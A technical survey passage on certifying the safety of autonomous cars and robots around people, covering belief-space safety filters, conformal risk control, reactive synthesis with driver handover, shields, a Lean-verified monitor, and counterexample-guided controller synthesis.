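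V(z) = min{ g(x), max over u_R of [ min over u_H in U(z) of V(F(z, u_R, u_H)) ] }

Here g(x) is the safety margin, U(z) contains the actions available to the remaining types, and F updates the positions and the beliefs together. The state has 18 variables: five for the car, two for the person and eleven for the beliefs. That is far too many for a grid, so Hu uses a neural network trained by reinforcement learning against an adversary.

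Hu used 1,000 simulated trials against an opponent trained to cause failures to compare this filter with one that ignores beliefs. A trial counts as a failure if the car hits the person or leaves the road.

| | Filter with beliefs | Filter without beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Completed the task within 10 seconds | 99.8% | 37.6% |

The opponent learned to move in ways that kept the car's probabilities for each type of person nearly equal, so the car was slow to identify which type it faced.

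The filter with beliefs understandably completes more tasks, but it is also safer, which is surprising because the filter without beliefs guards against more human actions. If both value functions were exact, the filter without beliefs would never fail from inside its safe set. But both are approximations, and guarding against more actions leaves a smaller safe set. Perhaps more of its trials began outside that set, or the network learned the harder game less well.

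### Certifying only where inference is reliable

The filter with beliefs would guarantee safety if V were exact and the person's actions always belonged to a type the car had not ruled out. Hu calls the second condition the *Inference Hypothesis*. It fails, for example, if a Segway rider starts slowly and speeds up after the car has ruled out a Segway.

Hu first certified the filter directly, by sampling 20,000 starting states from the learned safe set and simulating ten seconds from each. Of these runs, 438 were unsafe, which certifies 97.34% safety with β = 10⁻⁵. Inference failed in 475 runs, and 338 of those (71%) were unsafe, compared with about 0.5% of the runs where inference worked.

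One way to certify a higher level is to accept only states with a larger V. This raised the figure to 98.7%, but it shrinks the safe set everywhere, including where inference works well.

Hu instead rejects only the states where inference is likely to fail. A classifier trained on a million simulated starting states predicts whether inference will hold for the whole run. Hu calls the states that pass this check the *trusted inference region* and draws the 20,000 test runs only from this region.

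| | Whole learned safe set | Trusted inference region |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 20,000 runs | 438 | 107 |
| of which inference was wrong | 338 | 101 |
| of which inference was right | 100 | 6 |
| Certified safety | 97.34% | 99.21% |

The classifier seems to remove more than inference errors, because failures with correct inference also fell, from 100 to 6. Perhaps situations in which people are hard to read are also difficult in other ways.

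The 99.21% excludes starts that the classifier rejects, which made up 4.67% of starts in Hu's test data. For those, the car has to use a more cautious filter, if it has one certified for that state, or hand control to a human driver. Suppose the classifier rejects 467 of 10,000 starts. The certificate covers the other 9,533 and implies that about 9,458 of them are safe. The direct certificate implies that about 9,734 of all 10,000 are safe. Restricting the filter therefore gives a better overall guarantee only if the fallback keeps the car safe in at least 276 of the 467 rejected starts, or 59%.

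A good fallback may do that easily, but someone has to show that it does, and the person is hard to predict in these starts. When Hu's comparison sets both methods to the same certified safety level, the direct method has to reject many more starts, so the classifier makes the filter more useful.

Even a 99.21% success rate is low for a public road. Over 100 encounters with such an opponent, a failure rate of 0.79% would give a 55% chance of at least one failure. Ordinary pedestrians don't try to deceive cars, so the failure rate with them might be much lower, but the certificate doesn't establish that.

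### Control barrier functions with an adjustable margin

A filter can also work without solving a game in advance. A *control barrier function* is a function h(x) that is zero or higher in safe states, and for which some robot action always keeps h from falling too fast. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues define h as the squared distance between robot and person, in metres, minus 1. They require that

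rate of change of h ≥ −h

The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. At a distance of 3 metres, h is 8 and the gap may close at up to 1.33 m/s. At 2 metres, the limit is 0.75 m/s, and at 1 metre the gap may not close at all. The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the planned one by solving an optimisation problem small enough for a computer to solve at every step.

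How fast the gap closes also depends on what the person does next, which the robot has to predict. The researchers therefore add a margin λ and permit an action only if

predicted rate of change of h + h ≥ λ

The value of λ is chosen by *conformal risk control*, which limits the average of a loss rather than how often an error exceeds a bound, as conformal prediction does. Here, the loss is the amount by which the error in the left side exceeds λ. The method picks the smallest λ that keeps the average loss at or below 0.01, with a small correction for the limited sample. It gives some data more weight because successive moments of a run are not exchangeable.

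The researchers use Markov's inequality to turn this average into a probability. If a quantity is never negative and averages 0.01, it can exceed 1 at most 1% of the time. A 99% guarantee for one time step therefore needs a margin of 1 on top of λ. That margin is large, since h is only 3 at a distance of two metres. The paper's algorithm appears to leave it out.

The guarantee also covers only one step at a time. An eight-second run has 80 steps, and if each step independently had a 1% chance of a violation, about 55% of runs would contain at least one.

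The researchers tested a version with a fixed λ and a version in which a small neural network adjusts λ to the situation. In the head-on test, one simulated person randomly passes the robot on the left or right. In the crowd test, a model trained on recorded pedestrians controls several people. They ran each filter 100 times in the head-on test and 500 times in the crowd test.

| | Collisions | Constraint violated | Goal reached |
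|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, no margin | 16.0% | 57.0% | 100.0% |
| Head-on, fixed margin | 0.0% | 1.0% | 14.0% |
| Head-on, adjusted margin | 2.0% | 15.0% | 78.0% |
| Crowd, no margin | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Crowd, fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Crowd, adjusted margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

Adjusting the margin gives the best balance. In the crowd, it caused fewer collisions than the fixed margin, perhaps because an overcautious robot spends longer among people. But the robot still had 15 collisions in 500 runs (3%), and Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that it does not meet the 99% target. They attribute this to errors in the network that predicts λ, and expect both versions to do worse if people behave differently from those in the training data.

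### What the certificates assume about people

Hu's bound holds for one fixed opponent policy, because the 20,000 runs vary where the encounter starts but not how the opponent chooses its actions. The guarantee is therefore much narrower than one from a Hamilton-Jacobi proof.

Hu argues that the fixed opponent is still a useful test because it exploits the filter aggressively, so less aggressive people should cause no more failures. This is plausible but unproven. The training may have missed a more damaging strategy, and someone who isn't trying to cause a collision can still do something the opponent never does, such as stopping in the road to pick up a phone. A β of 10⁻⁵ covers only the risk of an unlucky sample and doesn't account for the risk that real people behave differently from the simulated ones.

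Hu also assumes that the filter does not change the distribution of encounters. This should matter little in simulation, because the filter is active in every test run and the results already include the opponent's reactions to it. It matters more on a real road, where people may adapt to the car. It also matters more for methods that calibrate on data from one controller and then deploy another, because the calibration and deployment cases are then no longer exchangeable.

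### Recalibrating as people react

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, whose simulated pedestrian moved aside as the car drove closer, carry a guarantee from one controller to the next by limiting how strongly people can react. Let r be the current radius of the safety region and q the radius that the latest data supports. Let κ be the most by which the person's path can shift for each metre of change in the radius. The next radius then has to be at least q plus κ times the change. When q is smaller than r, the smallest radius that satisfies this is

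(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

In the drone experiment, the radius r was 8 metres, the data supported a radius q of about 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was about 3.82 metres. This was 2.51 metres larger than q, to allow for the other drones' reactions to the 4.18-metre reduction in radius. After five updates, the radius was close to 1 metre.

If the first radius is safe and κ is below 1, this rule guarantees with 95% confidence that the next region contains at least 90% of paths. The researchers prove that the radius settles if κ is below one third. Their drone experiment did not meet that condition, but the radius still settled. The 95% confidence applies to each update separately, so over 20 updates with independent samples, the chance that at least one guarantee is wrong could be as high as 64%.

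The method assumes that a small change in the car's plan causes only a small change in the person's path. This is reasonable when the person just steps slightly further aside, but doubtful when they are deciding whether to cross first, because a slightly slower car may change their decision and move their path by several metres. Engineers can use data to estimate the limit on how much the path changes in response to the plan, but they may not have observed the point at which people change their minds.

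*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies a similar bound to control barrier functions. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the approach to teams of robots that carry a load, fly in formation or track a target together. Reactions are easier to bound in such a team because the same designers wrote all the robots' controllers. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead reweights the old data to account for the change of policy.

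Binny and Dixit recalibrate repeatedly until the safety region stops changing, instead of bounding the reaction at each update. Their guarantee applies only once the region has stopped changing. They prove that the process converges if each round shrinks the differences between possible distributions of behaviour. In their two-vehicle simulation, the vehicle reached its goal without a collision in 90.5% of runs after a single calibration and 96.5% after repeated calibration. With three vehicles, recalibration alone did not help (88.5% against 87.5%), but retraining the predictor each time raised success to 97%. When they ran recalibration alone for longer, the regions began to change again, so the earlier stopping point was not stable.

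Huriot and colleagues adjust their filter while it runs, which avoids assumptions about how behaviour changes. After each step, the filter checks whether its prediction of V was too optimistic. If so, the filter switches to the fallback policy more readily. Over a long run, the share of steps on which its error bound fails approaches a chosen target, such as 10%.

This guarantee is weak for short encounters. With a typical adjustment rate of 0.05 and a target of 10%, the theorem allows an error rate of up to 29% over the first 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten decisions per second. The errors could also all occur close to people. The filter measures its errors against its own learned V, so a state that V wrongly marks as safe may never count as an error. Huriot and colleagues describe the result as a "soft" guarantee.

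If people react too strongly, no calibration method can give a useful guarantee for every possible environment. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) proves this for predictions that change the data they are about, with bank lending as the main example. The paper defines L as the most that the distribution of data can change relative to a change in the predictor. If L is 1 or more, any method that works from a limited sample will, in some environments, either miss its target or return a region that contains every possible outcome. A robot given such a region would have to stop, because the person could be anywhere.

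When L is below 1, a guarantee is possible but takes roughly 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9. These are worst-case results over all environments with a given L, so a particular crossing may need less data. To rely on that, engineers would have to know something more about how people react there, which they may not be able to learn from the old controller's data.

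## Building controllers that stay safe and know when their assumptions fail

If engineers can't be sure how people will react to a robot, they can write down the assumptions its controller relies on, have the robot check them while it runs, and decide in advance what it should do if a check fails. *Reactive synthesis* constructs a controller based on written assumptions of this kind.

### Specifications with assumptions

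The engineer writes a formula of the form

assumptions about the environment → guarantees by the system

The environment is everything the controller doesn't control, including people. A formula in linear temporal logic states the assumptions about the environment and what the controller must guarantee in return. Its variables are true or false at each time step. A program treats the formula as a game in which, at each step, the environment sets its variables and the controller then sets its own. If the controller can win against every environment that meets the assumptions, the formula is *realizable*. The winning strategy is a finite machine that lists the controller's reply in each situation, and it needs no separate proof that it satisfies the formula.

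For arbitrary formulas, the computation needed for synthesis grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Robotics tools therefore often use a restricted class called GR(1), for which the growth is singly exponential, as Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Realizability Is Not Enough*. A GR(1) formula can contain starting conditions, rules for every step, and events that must happen again and again.

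Sadigh gives an abstract example with two variables, which fits a car at a pedestrian crossing. At each step the crossing is clear or occupied, and the car drives or waits. The assumption is that pedestrians occupy the crossing again and again. The car has to guarantee that

- it waits whenever the crossing is occupied
- it drives again and again.

No controller can do this, because if pedestrians occupy the crossing at every step, the assumption holds but the car waits forever. A plan that lets the environment always force a failure is called a *counterstrategy*.

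### Turning a counterstrategy into assumptions

When no controller can meet the specification, Sadigh uses the counterstrategy to work out what the car has to assume about others, and when it should call its human driver. The method first appeared in work by Li, Sadigh and colleagues, in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*. It has six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the counterstrategy. Each node is a state, and each edge combines a move by the environment with a reply that the rules allow the controller.
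2. Mark the failure states. In some, the controller will have no permitted reply to the next move. Others form loops in which the environment can hold the controller forever. Shrink each loop to a single node.
3. Delete every state from which failure is fewer than T steps away, where T is the number of steps the driver needs to respond.
4. Give each remaining edge a cost, and find the cheapest set of edges that cuts every path from the start towards failure. This is a standard problem called *minimum cut*.
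5. Turn each cut edge into an assumption of the form "in state a, the environment's next move is not b".
6. Synthesise a controller that is correct under these assumptions, and add a monitor that alerts the driver as soon as someone makes one of the excluded moves.

An edge that leads straight to a failure state costs 1. Any other edge costs

penalty × (steps to the nearest failure) / (number of moves open to the environment)

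The designer chooses the penalty so that this stays below 1. With a penalty of 0.1 and four possible moves, an edge has a cost of 0.05 if it starts two steps from failure and 0.25 if it starts ten steps away. Earlier alerts have a higher cost because the driver then has to drive for longer. Dividing by the number of possible moves assumes, for simplicity, that the environment chooses each move with equal probability.

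People don't move at random, but Sadigh notes that the method also works with other probabilities, which could come from a learned human model. Errors in that model would do less harm here than in a planner. They might cause more alerts than necessary, but the guarantee would still hold because every cut blocks all paths to failure and the monitor checks people's actual moves.

However, the assumptions the algorithm produces can be far too strong. At the pedestrian crossing, every starting state is one step from the loop in which the car waits forever. The algorithm has to cut all three edges into that loop, and the resulting assumptions together rule out the crossing ever being occupied at the next step. As long as the car obeys its own rule about waiting, no pedestrian traffic can satisfy both these assumptions and the original one that pedestrians keep coming, so the new controller's guarantee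 never applies. In practice, the driver would get an alert whenever a pedestrian appeared.

It would be enough to make the much weaker assumption that the crossing is clear again and again. But a monitor can't check this, because the next gap may still come however long the car has waited. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) point out in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* that nobody can observe the violation of such an assumption at any particular moment. One compromise is to add a deadline, since a monitor with a timer can check the assumption that the crossing clears within 60 seconds.

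### Four criteria for calling the driver

In a 2013 policy statement, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration described cars that drive themselves under certain conditions while a driver remains available for occasional control, with "sufficiently comfortable transition time". Li and colleagues derive four criteria from it:

- *Monitoring*: the controller decides whether to alert the driver from what has happened so far, without relying on predictions.
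- *Minimally intervening*: it keeps the total cost of the cut edges as low as possible, so that it calls the driver only when necessary.
- *Prescient*: it alerts the driver at least T steps before an unsafe state.
- *Conditionally correct*: the automatic controller operates correctly until the alert and for T − 1 steps afterwards.

The algorithm provably meets all four if the counterstrategy forces failure as quickly as possible and every failure state is at least T steps from the start.

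Their main example has three cars on a road divided into numbered squares. Automated car A must follow car B and keep it in view, and car C drives in the other lane. Car A can see two squares ahead if nothing is in the way. A and C can each advance up to two squares per step, but B can advance only one. As mentioned earlier, no automatic controller can guarantee success in this case, because C can move between A and B and block A's view and path.

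At the start, A is on square 4, B on 6 and C on 1. With T = 1, the algorithm excludes three combinations of moves in the first step:

| Car B | Car C |
|---|---|
| Advances to 8 | Advances to 5 |
| Stays on 6 | Advances to 3 |
| Stays on 6 | Advances to 5 |

These are ordinary moves. The driver gets an alert if B stands still and C drives forward in its own lane. The danger may also be slight, because the specification counts losing sight of B as a failure, as it does a crash. A designer who cares less about following B could weaken that requirement and get fewer alerts.

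One step is also the longest warning the theorem guarantees from this position. The start is one step from a state in which C can force a failure, so the condition for T = 2 doesn't hold.

### The driver is a second person to model

Choosing T requires a model of the person inside the car, but the learned human models discussed so far predict people outside it. Sadigh cites reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, depending on the task and the driver, from a 1982 study by Triggs and others of how quickly drivers react to things on the road. Someone reading a message while the car drives itself may well take longer.

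At an ordinary speed of 10 m/s, the car in the earlier roadside example needs 15 metres to stop with its automatic reaction time of 0.5 seconds. If a driver has to respond to an alert first, the car needs 20 metres at a reaction time of 1 second and 35 metres at 2.5 seconds. If each step lasts half a second, a reaction time of 2.5 seconds requires T = 5.

The theorem also doesn't cover what the driver does after taking over, or what happens if they never do. The monitor calls the driver when other road users could still force a failure, and a driver with the same view and possible moves as the automatic controller couldn't guarantee success either. Handover helps if the driver can see or do something the controller can't, or if the other road users aren't trying to cause a failure. In the three-car example, the driver might see B over the roof of C, or decide that losing sight of B doesn't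 matter.

Li and colleagues suggest that, while the driver is in control, the car keep checking whether the automatic controller could meet its specification again from the current state. Once it could, the car would tell the driver so that control can be handed back. They leave the details to future work.

*Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems* (2015) proposes advising the person instead of handing over control. When the controller can't guarantee safety on its own, the method computes guidelines that keep the system safe while restricting the person as little as possible. The paper doesn't address how to present this advice, which could matter a great deal when the person has only two seconds to follow it.

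Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, include the driver in the game. They start with a simulated driver in ACT-R, a program that imitates how people perceive, decide and act in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. A learning algorithm feeds sequences of inputs to the simulated driver. Each input is one of four levels of *time headway*, the distance to the car in front divided by the driver's speed. The algorithm builds a finite-state machine that gives the same responses as the simulated driver, and corrects it whenever a random test shows a difference. The final machine has 13 states and 52 transitions.

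The researchers then used a synthesis tool to find a strategy with three modes. Normally the car accepts the driver's acceleration. When the risk is low, it gives a hint that prompts the driver to reconsider. When headway or time to collision falls below a critical limit, it overrides the driver and brakes.

The strategy guarantees that the car won't overtake the one in front before reaching its destination, if the driver behaves like the learned machine. This is a strong condition because the machine, unlike a real driver, always responds the same way in the same state. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose testing the strategy on the full simulated driver and refining the machine when the strategy fails, but they had not yet done this in their study.

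Li and colleagues reject overriding the driver as unsafe because nobody can model the car's surroundings completely. Whether the system should override seems to depend on who is more likely to have misread the situation. An override helps if the driver has missed a stopped car, but does harm if the system has mistaken a shadow for one.

### What the controller may do after an assumption fails

Bloem and colleagues describe a basic problem with formulas of the form "if assumption, then guarantee". Once the assumption is false, the formula is true whatever the controller does. In their example, a flight control system must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If too many arrive, a synthesised controller may stop serving any of them and still meet its specification. Similarly, if a car's specification assumes that nobody moves faster than 2 m/s, it no longer requires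 the car to brake once somebody has run.

The controller can even meet the specification by making the assumption false. Suppose a car must eventually drive on, assuming that the pedestrian in front of it eventually leaves the crossing. The car can meet this specification by stopping so close that the pedestrian can't get past. GR(1) tools prevent some behavior of this kind, because the controller has to obey its step-by-step safety rules until the environment breaks one of its own. They don't stop the car from blocking the pedestrian, because the assumption that the pedestrian eventually leaves is not a step-by-step rule.

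Engineers can test a specification for this flaw by replacing the controller's obligations with an impossible goal. If the controller can still satisfy the modified specification, it can do so only by making an assumption fail.

Conner and colleagues run this test before synthesis, then check the finished controller for dead ends and for loops from which it can't reach its goal. Their software won't build a controller if the check finds such a loop. They tested several ways of writing specifications for robots whose actions can fail and need retrying, in six comparisons that included a coffee maker, a warehouse-style task and a quadcopter. Only one way of writing the retry requirements gave usable controllers in all six, under both encodings tested. Another produced some controllers that met their formal specification but could enter loops from which they couldn't reach the goal. These failures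 involved the robot's own actions, but a specification about people could fail in the same way.

Bloem and colleagues review several methods that require more of the controller after an assumption is violated. A *k-resilient* controller keeps its guarantees if no more than k violations occur between violation-free periods long enough for it to recover. *Robust synthesis* allows violations to weaken the guarantees, but only in proportion to how badly the environment has broken the assumptions. If one pedestrian runs, a car built this way may commit at most a small lapse, such as braking harder than its comfort rules allow. Someone still has to decide how to measure the size of a violation. Existing methods also optimise for the worst case, so the controller may do less than it could when people are cooperative.

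### Assuming that people will brake

Instead of listing what other people will not do, designers can specify what people will do when a collision threatens. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, take this approach. Their *shield* is a safety filter that works with any planner, including one that ignores people. It relies on three assumptions:

- People give absolute priority to avoiding a collision.
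- They allow for the possibility that the robot will carry out its *backup action*, such as braking gradually in a straight line.
- If they can't ensure safety in any other way, they choose some action from a *human backup set*.

In the experiments, the human backup set contained every combination of braking at a rate between 0.5 and 1 (in the simulation's units) and steering up to 18 degrees to either side. People who can still keep themselves safe may do whatever they like, so the shield doesn't assume that everyone always brakes. A robot is *safe modulo fault* if it never collides with anyone who satisfies these assumptions. Inala and colleagues stress that they don't use "fault" to assign blame for an accident.

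Before each action, the shield checks whether the robot could still recover afterwards:

1. Compute the state that the planner's action would lead to.
2. Suppose that the robot then carries out its backup action while the person does anything in the human backup set. Compute a range for each position, speed and heading that includes every possible outcome of the next step.
3. Repeat this for a fixed number of steps. If no outcome includes a collision and both have stopped by the end, the robot may carry out the planner's action.
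4. Otherwise, carry out the backup action now.

Calculating with ranges instead of single runs is called *abstract interpretation*. The ranges include every outcome possible under the assumptions, so the shield never accepts an action from which the robot couldn't recover under those assumptions. The ranges can also be wider than necessary, so the shield sometimes rejects a safe action.

The proof shows that whenever it is the person's turn to act, either they can keep themselves safe even if the robot brakes, or the robot is in a state that has passed the check. In the first case, the person's priorities ensure that they keep themselves safe. In the second, the robot can brake while the person uses an action from the backup set. Neither case leads to a collision, and the robot's next action preserves this condition.

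Suppose that a robot car's backup action is to brake, and that the car and a driver behind it are both travelling at 10 m/s. If the robot brakes at 5 m/s², it stops in 10 metres, but a driver who brakes at only 2.5 m/s² needs 20, so the gap between them must be more than 10 metres to avoid a collision. If the robot also brakes at 2.5 m/s², the gap doesn't shrink, but the robot needs 20 metres of clear road ahead instead of 10.

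In this calculation, as in the shield's check, the driver starts braking immediately. A reaction time of one second would add 10 metres to the required gap. Inala and colleagues note that the backup sets may vary over time, so designers could allow for a delay by letting the driver do anything during the first second. Their proof also starts with both vehicles at rest. When another car comes into view at speed, the designer needs to know that the robot could recover at that moment.

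The researchers tested the shield in simulations of merging, crossing an intersection and turning left across oncoming traffic. They combined it with an aggressive planner that drives to its goal as fast as possible and ignores everyone else. For comparison, they tested the same planner without a shield, and a handcrafted planner that assumes people will keep their current velocity and tries to avoid them.

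In 100 simulations with artificial drivers, the shielded robot had no collisions and was much faster than the handcrafted planner, which had some. However, the researchers had tuned the shield to be as aggressive as possible while remaining safe with these same drivers, so the result isn't the fresh test that a statistical certificate needs.

Inala and colleagues also had 18 people control the other car with a keyboard. The participants were supposed to put safety first but drive aggressively and try to reach their goal before the robot. In this test, the handcrafted planner was somewhat *safer* than the shield, though slower. If the proof and the program are correct, every collision with the shielded robot involved a person who broke an assumption, perhaps by braking too late. They suggest more cautious settings based on data from real drivers.

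### A monitor with a machine-checked proof

A correct design can still fail if a programmer makes a mistake when turning it into code. *LEANSAFEHRC* (Rashid, 2026) avoids this step for a monitor that supervises a robot working beside a person. The monitor is written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, so the proofs are about the same definitions that run.

The monitor receives the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, and signals that show whether a person is present and whether there is an emergency. It compares the measurements with four thresholds and picks an action:

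| Risk | What causes it | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No violation | Continue |
| Warning | Person within the warning distance, or robot too fast | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Person within the stopping distance, or too much force | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop |

Rashid proves in Lean that

- the monitor always picks an action that the safety policy permits at the current level of risk
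- the same measurements always lead to the same action, and a higher risk leads to a stronger one
- the robot continues without restriction only when the risk level is "safe"
- no permitted action is less restrictive than the one the monitor picks
- an additional violation never lowers the risk level.

The proofs are fairly simple, because the monitor is essentially a table with rules for choosing the row. They rule out errors such as a forgotten case that lets the robot continue at full speed after an emergency signal. The monitor chose the expected actions in seven example situations, from an absent worker to an emergency.

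The proofs don't cover how the robot obtains its measurements or how engineers choose the thresholds. If a camera misses the worker, the monitor will correctly apply its rules to wrong information and let the robot continue. The theorems hold for every choice of thresholds, even a stopping distance of one centimetre. If the robot takes half a second to stop, a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 0.75 metres in that time. The stopping distance therefore has to be larger than 0.75 metres plus the distance the robot travels while stopping.

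The monitor also evaluates each moment separately, so it responds the same way to a worker one metre away whether they are approaching or leaving. Its thresholds therefore have to allow for a worker approaching quickly. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to live sensors or a physical robot, and lists prediction as future work.

### When people leave the assumed set

These methods respond to unexpected behaviour in different ways:

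| Method | Assumption about people | Response when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis with a handover (Li and colleagues) | Others avoid the excluded moves, and the driver responds within T steps | Alerts the driver, with no guarantee if the driver doesn't respond |
| Synthesis with a learned driver (Hajnorouzi and colleagues) | The driver acts like the learned machine | Brakes if headway or time to collision is too low, without a guarantee |
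| Shield (Inala and colleagues) | People use a backup action when nothing else ensures safety | Brakes if the robot might not be able to recover, without a guarantee |
| LeanSafeHRC (Rashid) | Nobody moves faster than the thresholds allow for | Slows or stops as usual, possibly too late |

Only the handover method checks its assumptions about other road users directly. It can do this because those assumptions are about visible moves, such as car C advancing to square 5. The shield's assumptions are partly about what people believe. If a driver approaches an intersection without braking, they may be distracted, or they may have seen that they can pass safely. The robot can't tell which, so it can't tell whether the driver has broken an assumption. Belief-space safety filters adjust to what a person appears to be doing, but they consider only the types of person that the designers have listed.

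All of these methods except the handover fall back on braking, which is sometimes dangerous. Rashid's safety policy permits an emergency stop at every level of risk. This is a bad rule for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. It is usually reasonable for a robot arm, although an arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a table may keep pressing.

Inala and colleagues therefore tested other backup actions in simulation. On a highway, the robot pulled over to the right-most lane instead of stopping where it was, and had no collisions. For an intersection, they defined a zone in which the robot must not stop. If the robot needed its backup action there, it drove through and braked on the other side. Unlike the original shield, the new one never stopped the robot in the zone, though the robot took slightly longer to reach its goal. Both shields avoided all collisions with the artificial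 drivers.

These backup actions depend more on the surroundings than braking does. Pulling over requires a free lane, and driving through an intersection requires a clear exit. The shield has to check for these conditions, or the robot may choose an escape route that isn't available. With reactive synthesis, engineers can write "never stop in the intersection" into the specification alongside "never collide". If no controller can guarantee both, the synthesis program reports this before the car is on the road, and they can decide which assumption to add or which requirement to relax.

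## Using proofs and counterexamples to improve each other

Reactive synthesis works with variables that are true or false, but steering and acceleration vary continuously. A program can still construct a controller for continuous motion if a falsifier keeps giving it counterexamples. In *Oracle-Guided Design and Analysis of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ghosh (2019) argues more generally that guaranteeing safety requires feedback between design and verification.

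### Building a controller from its counterexamples

*Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* is a loop in which one step proposes a controller and another tries to defeat it:

1. Choose one example of how the person might behave.
2. Find a controller that meets the specification for every example collected so far. If there is none, report that the problem has no solution.
3. Search the human behaviour set for behaviour that defeats this controller.
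4. If the search finds some, add it to the examples and go back to step 2. If a complete search finds none, the controller is correct for the whole set.

In the earlier example, a car approaches a person at the roadside who can reach its path in one second. The car passes first if it can and brakes otherwise. Suppose the controller's only adjustable setting is the approach speed, up to 10 m/s, and step 2 always picks the highest speed that works for the examples so far.

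At 10 m/s, the worst moment for the person to step out is when the car is just over 10 metres away, because it is then slightly too far away to pass first and has the least room to brake. The highest speed from which it can stop in 10 metres is 7.81 m/s, so that is the next proposed speed.

| Round | Proposed speed | Distances at which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m/s | 10 to 15 m |
| 2 | 7.81 m/s | 7.81 to 10 m |
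| 3 | 6.68 m/s | 6.68 to 7.81 m |
| 4 | 6.05 m/s | 6.05 to 6.68 m |
| 8 | 5.19 m/s | 5.19 to 5.28 m |

The proposals approach 5 m/s, the highest safe speed, but never reach it. Each later round closes only about a third of the remaining gap.

### Using one solver for both steps

In chapter 8 of the dissertation, Sadigh applies this loop to specifications in signal temporal logic, which gives each run a safety margin. Raman, Donzé and colleagues first published the method in *Reactive Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2015), where they also used it to control a building's climate.

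The controller's plan u is a list of N actions, and the disturbance w is a list of N actions by the other agents. The method needs the dynamics to be linear:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B_u·u(t) + B_w·w(t)

Both steps then become *mixed-integer linear programs*. These are optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole numbers are there because a margin contains minimums and maximums, which aren't linear. For example, a program can express m = min(a, b) with a variable z that is 0 or 1 and a very large constant K:

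m ≤ a, m ≤ b, m ≥ a − K·z, m ≥ b − K·(1 − z)

If z is 0, m has to equal a, and if z is 1, m has to equal b. The first two constraints ensure that m is the smaller of a and b.

In step 2, the solver looks for a plan u with a positive margin against every collected w. In step 3, it keeps u fixed and looks for the permitted w with the lowest margin. A solver for such programs can find the true minimum, whereas the optimiser in the δ-bounded search may stop at a local minimum. If the true minimum is positive, no permitted behaviour defeats the plan.

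Mixed-integer programs are NP-hard, so large ones can take too long to solve. Sadigh expects the solving time to grow roughly in proportion to the number of state variables in practice, but warns that nested temporal operators take more computation. That would be a big advantage over a Hamilton-Jacobi grid, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. But the method requires a linear model, which excludes even the simple steering model in Sadigh's other simulations.

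The driving example therefore has two cars driving straight towards an intersection on crossing roads. The program controls one car's acceleration, and an adversary controls the other's. If the cars come within 2 metres of each other, the controlled car must stop for two seconds. Otherwise it should drive at about 1 m/s. In the simulated run, the controlled car stops after 8 seconds, lets the other car cross and drives on. The example uses no human data.

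The program replans at every step to meet a requirement indefinitely. If the requirement spans H steps, each plan covers 2H steps and keeps the actions the car has already committed to. Sadigh proves that the resulting endless run satisfies the specification if the program finds a plan every time. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the program will find one, so a real car would also need a fallback.

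### When the loop stops

If there are finitely many possible behaviours, the loop must stop. Each proposed controller already handles all the collected examples, so every counterexample is new, and eventually there are none left.

With infinitely many behaviours, the loop may run forever, as it does in the roadside example. Sadigh's remedy is to accept a plan once its lowest margin is above −ε, for some small tolerance ε. Let L be the most that the margin can change per unit of change in w. Then any two counterexamples are at least ε/L apart:

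1. Suppose a new counterexample w_j is closer than ε/L to an earlier one, w_i.
2. The current plan has a positive margin against w_i, because step 2 required it.
3. Going from w_i to w_j lowers the margin by less than ε, so the margin against w_j is above −ε.
4. The loop would then have accepted the plan instead of adding w_j, which is a contradiction.

A bounded set can contain only finitely many points this far apart, so the loop must end. If each of the N actions lies between 0 and 1, there can be at most about (√N · L/ε)^N counterexamples, which is 10^15 for N = 10, L = 1 and ε = 0.1. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the loop ends soon, although Sadigh found that a few rounds were enough at the intersection.

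L also has to include the effect of the dynamics. Sadigh's example calculates L from the specification alone, but a change of 0.1 m/s² in another car's acceleration, sustained for ten seconds, changes that car's position by 5 metres.

In the roadside example, let the margin be the distance left when the car stops. With a tolerance of 10 centimetres, the loop accepts 5.19 m/s in round 8, and the car may stop up to 9.7 centimetres too far. The designers can prevent this by requiring an extra 10 centimetres of margin from the start.

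Step 2 gets slower as the examples accumulate. Sadigh suggests keeping only the latest one to save time, but then the loop may oscillate between the same few counterexamples, a problem that Ghosh also describes. In the roadside case, suppose the program keeps only the example in which the person stepped out at just over 7.81 metres. The highest speed that works for this example is 10 m/s, because the car passes first. The next counterexample lowers the speed to 7.81 m/s again, and the loop alternates between the two speeds forever. Any plan the loop did accept would still be correct, because step 3 always checks the whole behaviour set.

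### If the search is incomplete

If a tester replaces the exact solver in step 3 with random sampling or a local optimiser, accepting a controller means only that the search found no counterexample. But if step 2 shows that no controller copes with the collected examples, that result still holds. The examples are all in the behaviour set, so a controller that fails against them can't be safe against the whole set.

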